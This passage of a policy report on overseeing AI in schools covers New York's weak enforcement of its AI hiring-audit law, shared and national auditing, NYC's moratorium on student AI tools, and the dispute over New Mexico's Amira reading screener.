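New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes an audit of that enforcement by the New York State Comptroller. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the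 department.

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but its enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. The comptroller has since raised concerns about the city's own use of AI, including its reliance on agencies to report which tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

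This evidence concerns employment, and only part of it carries over to education. A private university in New York would be covered when it uses such a tool to screen job applicants, but not when it uses one to screen students. The split between employer and vendor has a parallel in education, since a university that buys an essay grader also depends on the vendor for data. Schools could also escape a rule if they were allowed to decide whether it applies to them. For example, a school that has to audit only systems that "substantially" affect students could avoid an audit by describing its dropout scores as background information for advisers.

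Publicity is probably an even weaker remedy in schools, because a ten-year-old can't change schools over a biased reading test the way a job seeker can apply elsewhere. But a public school district may have less to fear than an employer from publishing a bad result, because students cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI. School boards can also order their staff to act on a bad result, which the New York law never required employers to do.

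A school board could give the person responsible for an AI system 30 days after an audit to correct each problem, suspend the system, or publish the reasons for leaving it unchanged. The auditor would then repeat the failed test. This would add little to the cost of the audit, and findings could no longer be ignored until the next audit.

### Sharing the work

New York's law also lets employers that use the same vendor's tool share an audit by pooling their data, as long as each contributes its own. The 18 employers in Wright and colleagues' study had posted only 13 different reports between them. Pooling would also help schools with too few students in a group to measure bias. But a pooled average can hide the tool's poor performance at one school, so each school should also get its own results, even if they are imprecise.

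Schools save only a modest amount of time by sharing oversight work. If ten schools used the same grader with the same marking criteria, they could share one essay sample and one analyst, which would cut each school's total from 281 hours to about 205. Most of the remaining work, such as reviewing alerts about a school's own students, needs local staff. A shared sample could also miss a mistake at one school, such as a teacher uploading the wrong criteria. Sharing helps more with expertise, because ten schools can jointly afford a statistician who would be too expensive for one.

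A national service could go further, since a vendor would find it harder to refuse a whole country than a single school. The Netherlands has some of what such a service would need. Its national audit office can examine algorithms, as Groves and colleagues mention, and its statistics office supplied the counts for the audit of DUO. But a national test would show only how a product performs in general and would miss how each school has set it up.

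Districts may not welcome so much central control. In CoSN's survey, 24% wanted their state to provide a list of approved options to protect student safety, while 55% preferred non-binding guidance. One respondent objected that states impose duties without paying for them. School authorities in Washington, D.C., ranked model policies on using AI in teaching first and templates for vetting products last among seven kinds of support they might want from the city's education agency, according to OSSE's *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026). Ohio has required its education department to write a model policy that districts can adopt (Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025)), which saves each district some drafting.

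| Remedy | What it helps with | Experience so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared audits | Small groups of students and scarce experts | New York employers pooled data on the same tool | An average can hide a fault at one school |
| National or state testing | Expertise and access to vendors | Dutch statisticians supplied counts for the DUO audit | Misses how each school uses the product |
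| Named board member | Unclear authority and forgotten findings | No measured results | Needs the power to stop a system |
| Paid reviewing time | Lack of staff hours | Tutors reviewed every AI message in the Eedi trial | A paid reviewer can still miss errors |

A small school should start with paid staff time for oversight and a named board member responsible for it, because it can arrange both itself. Shared audits would help most with systems that grade students or flag them as at risk, because differences between student groups matter there and one school has too little data to measure them. Published prices for these audits are hard to find, so schools should ask for quotes jointly.

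### Not using the systems

A school that can't oversee a system can also decide not to use it. In 2025, parents in New York City began campaigning for a moratorium. One of them, Kelly Clancy, had become alarmed when her fourth-grade son told her that AI reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. In September 2026, the city announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that students use in elementary and middle schools, Keierleber reports. Los Angeles then announced restrictions for students of all ages.

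The parents argue that schools adopted these tools without adequate safeguards and that the benefits to learning are unclear. The second point is hard to dispute, because few strong studies have tested AI tools on students in US schools. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, partly agrees. He told Keierleber that AI can hold students back when it is used casually and without teachers' oversight, but he also thinks it can be valuable when it helps students explore what they are learning in more depth.

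A one-year moratorium protects students from untested tools at school but produces no evidence by itself. New York could use the year to run trials in a few volunteer schools, decide which results would justify bringing a tool back, and train the people who would oversee it. Otherwise it will face the same choice in September 2027 with little new evidence. The moratorium also covers only tools that students use themselves, so it would not stop an office from using software to predict who will drop out.

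Opting out can be harder when AI is part of a product that schools already use, such as Google's search engine. Los Angeles disabled AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate the company.

### New Mexico's reading screener

The dispute in New Mexico is over Amira, an AI program meant to find young children who need help by listening to them read aloud and noting where they struggle. The state adopted it in 2025 and initially required districts to test children from kindergarten to second grade three times a year. Jaime Casap, a former Google executive, makes the fullest case for the program in the opinion piece *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* (2026).

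Casap cites state figures showing that Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, close to national estimates. The previous computer-based screener had flagged as many as 45%, often because a child's first language was not English. Wrongly flagged children may get help they don't need while others wait for it.

Opponents mainly worry about the recordings of children's voices. According to Casap, 35 state lawmakers wrote to the education department to ask what happens to the recordings. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused the screener after parents raised concerns that the company was using recordings to train commercial products, and districts across the state can now opt out. To answer this objection, the state would have to show what the contract allows and have an engineer check where the recordings go, because better reading results would not address it.

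The lower rate of flags is also weaker evidence of accuracy than Casap suggests. Suppose 170 of 1,000 first graders have dyslexia. A screener that flags 167 children could be right about 150 of them or only 60, and its flag rate would be the same. If the national estimates apply to New Mexico, the old screener must have flagged many children wrongly, but Amira could still be failing to flag children who need help. Casap acknowledges that speech recognition can misjudge children with accents or speech differences.

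Specialists could settle much of this by assessing a random sample of children Amira flagged and another of children it didn't, without knowing which were which. They would need to report results separately for children whose first language is not English. Until then, a district that pauses Amira still has to identify its struggling readers, and if it returns to the old screener, nearly half of its first graders may be flagged again.
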